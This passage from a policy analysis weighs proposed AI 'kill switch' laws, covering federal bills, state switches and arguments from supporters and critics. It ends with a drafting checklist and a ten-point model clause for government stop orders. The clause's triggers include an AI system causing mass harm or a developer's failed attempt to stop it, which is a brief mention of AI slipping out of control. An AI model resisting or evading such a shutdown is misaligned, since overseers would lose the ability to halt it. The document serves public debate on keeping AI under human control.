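| UK amendment | Government opposes a kill switch | None adopted |

### The arguments for and against

Supporters' best arguments concern the developer's own switch. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to a car's brakes and expects developers that have a switch to win customers in riskier markets. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down, though those voters would not necessarily support letting a cabinet member give the order.

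Lieu defends the government's power by arguing that a clear authority and process would be better than an awkward use of export law. His argument is persuasive only if the new process limits officials more than export law does, and H.R. 9917 leaves the export law process in place.

Critics mostly object to the government's power. Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers have left unclear who would hold the power, what it would cover and what would trigger it. The AI Kill Switch Act names a holder and offers a range of measures, but it defines lost control so broadly that it settles little about the trigger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar complaint about the November proposals, and adds that the shutdown procedure needs to have been tested. CyberScoop's objection that a switch gives attackers a target applies to both parts of the bill.

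Some groups that support the bill have other priorities. ARI (2026) and other campaign groups signed a letter to Senate leaders that lists minimum demands for a federal law. The demands include binding safety standards, independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further, but not a power to order shutdowns.

There is a separate dispute over whether states should have their own switches. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress should control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. Separate state switches would also make wrongful stops more likely. If each of the 50 states independently had a 1% chance of ordering a wrongful stop in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be about 39%. A state could limit its order to its own residents, but a company may be unable to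 separate its users, as Anthropic found in June. Newsom replies that Washington has failed to act, and a state switch would be useful if federal officials ignored a real danger. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but its summary does not list shutdown orders among the rules it would block.

### A checklist for drafters

| Clause | Question to ask of the draft |
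|---|---|
| Coverage | Does it reach a model released last week, or one that its developer uses only internally? |
| Trigger | Would deleting one software test count as an emergency? |
| Holder | Can the same official start a stop and decide when it ends? |
| Measures | Must the official prefer a milder measure, and has the developer rehearsed it? |
| Duration | What happens to the order if nobody does anything? |
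| Notice | When do the developer, its customers and the legislature receive the reasons? |
| Review | Can a judge suspend the order within a week, and can the developer ask again after a repair? |
| Compensation | Who pays for a wrongful stop? |
| Penalties | Is it ever cheaper to disobey? |
| Secrecy | Who outside the executive can see all the evidence? |

The model clause below combines the stronger parts of these bills with the safeguards from emergency law and divided switches. Its figures are starting points.

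1. The secretary may issue a stop order only on reasonable grounds, stated in writing, for believing that an AI system has caused or will soon cause at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or that its developer has tried to stop it and failed.
2. The order must use the least disruptive measure likely to prevent the harm, provide for essential services that depend on the system, and state the conditions for lifting it.
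3. The order takes effect at once. It lapses after 72 hours unless three of the five members of an independent board confirm it, and then after 30 days unless four of them renew it on fresh evidence.
4. The secretary must give the developer the reasons and evidence with the order, publish the order within a day and report to the legislature within a week. The board may delay the publication of details that would help an attacker, until a date that it sets.
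5. While the order lasts, the developer or any customer who loses service may challenge it. A court must decide within seven days whether to suspend it, and the secretary must prove the grounds.
6. A developer that has met the conditions may ask for the order to end. If the secretary does not answer within three days, the board decides.
7. If a court finds that the evidence did not justify the order, the government must pay direct losses up to a fixed limit.
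8. A developer that disobeys must pay up to twice its daily revenue from the system, or $20 million a day if that is more.
9. The secretary must record every decision not to act on a reported incident, and the board must review those decisions each year.
10. No federal official may use another law to stop an AI system on the same grounds.

The words "will soon cause" let the secretary act before anybody dies, but also on a prediction that proves wrong. Supporters of strong executive power will object that an unelected board could end an order during an attack, while opponents of the switch will object that a single official can still close a company for three days. The clause leaves open whether states may have their own switches and whether an order can halt training as well as use. It also cannot recall weights a developer has already published.
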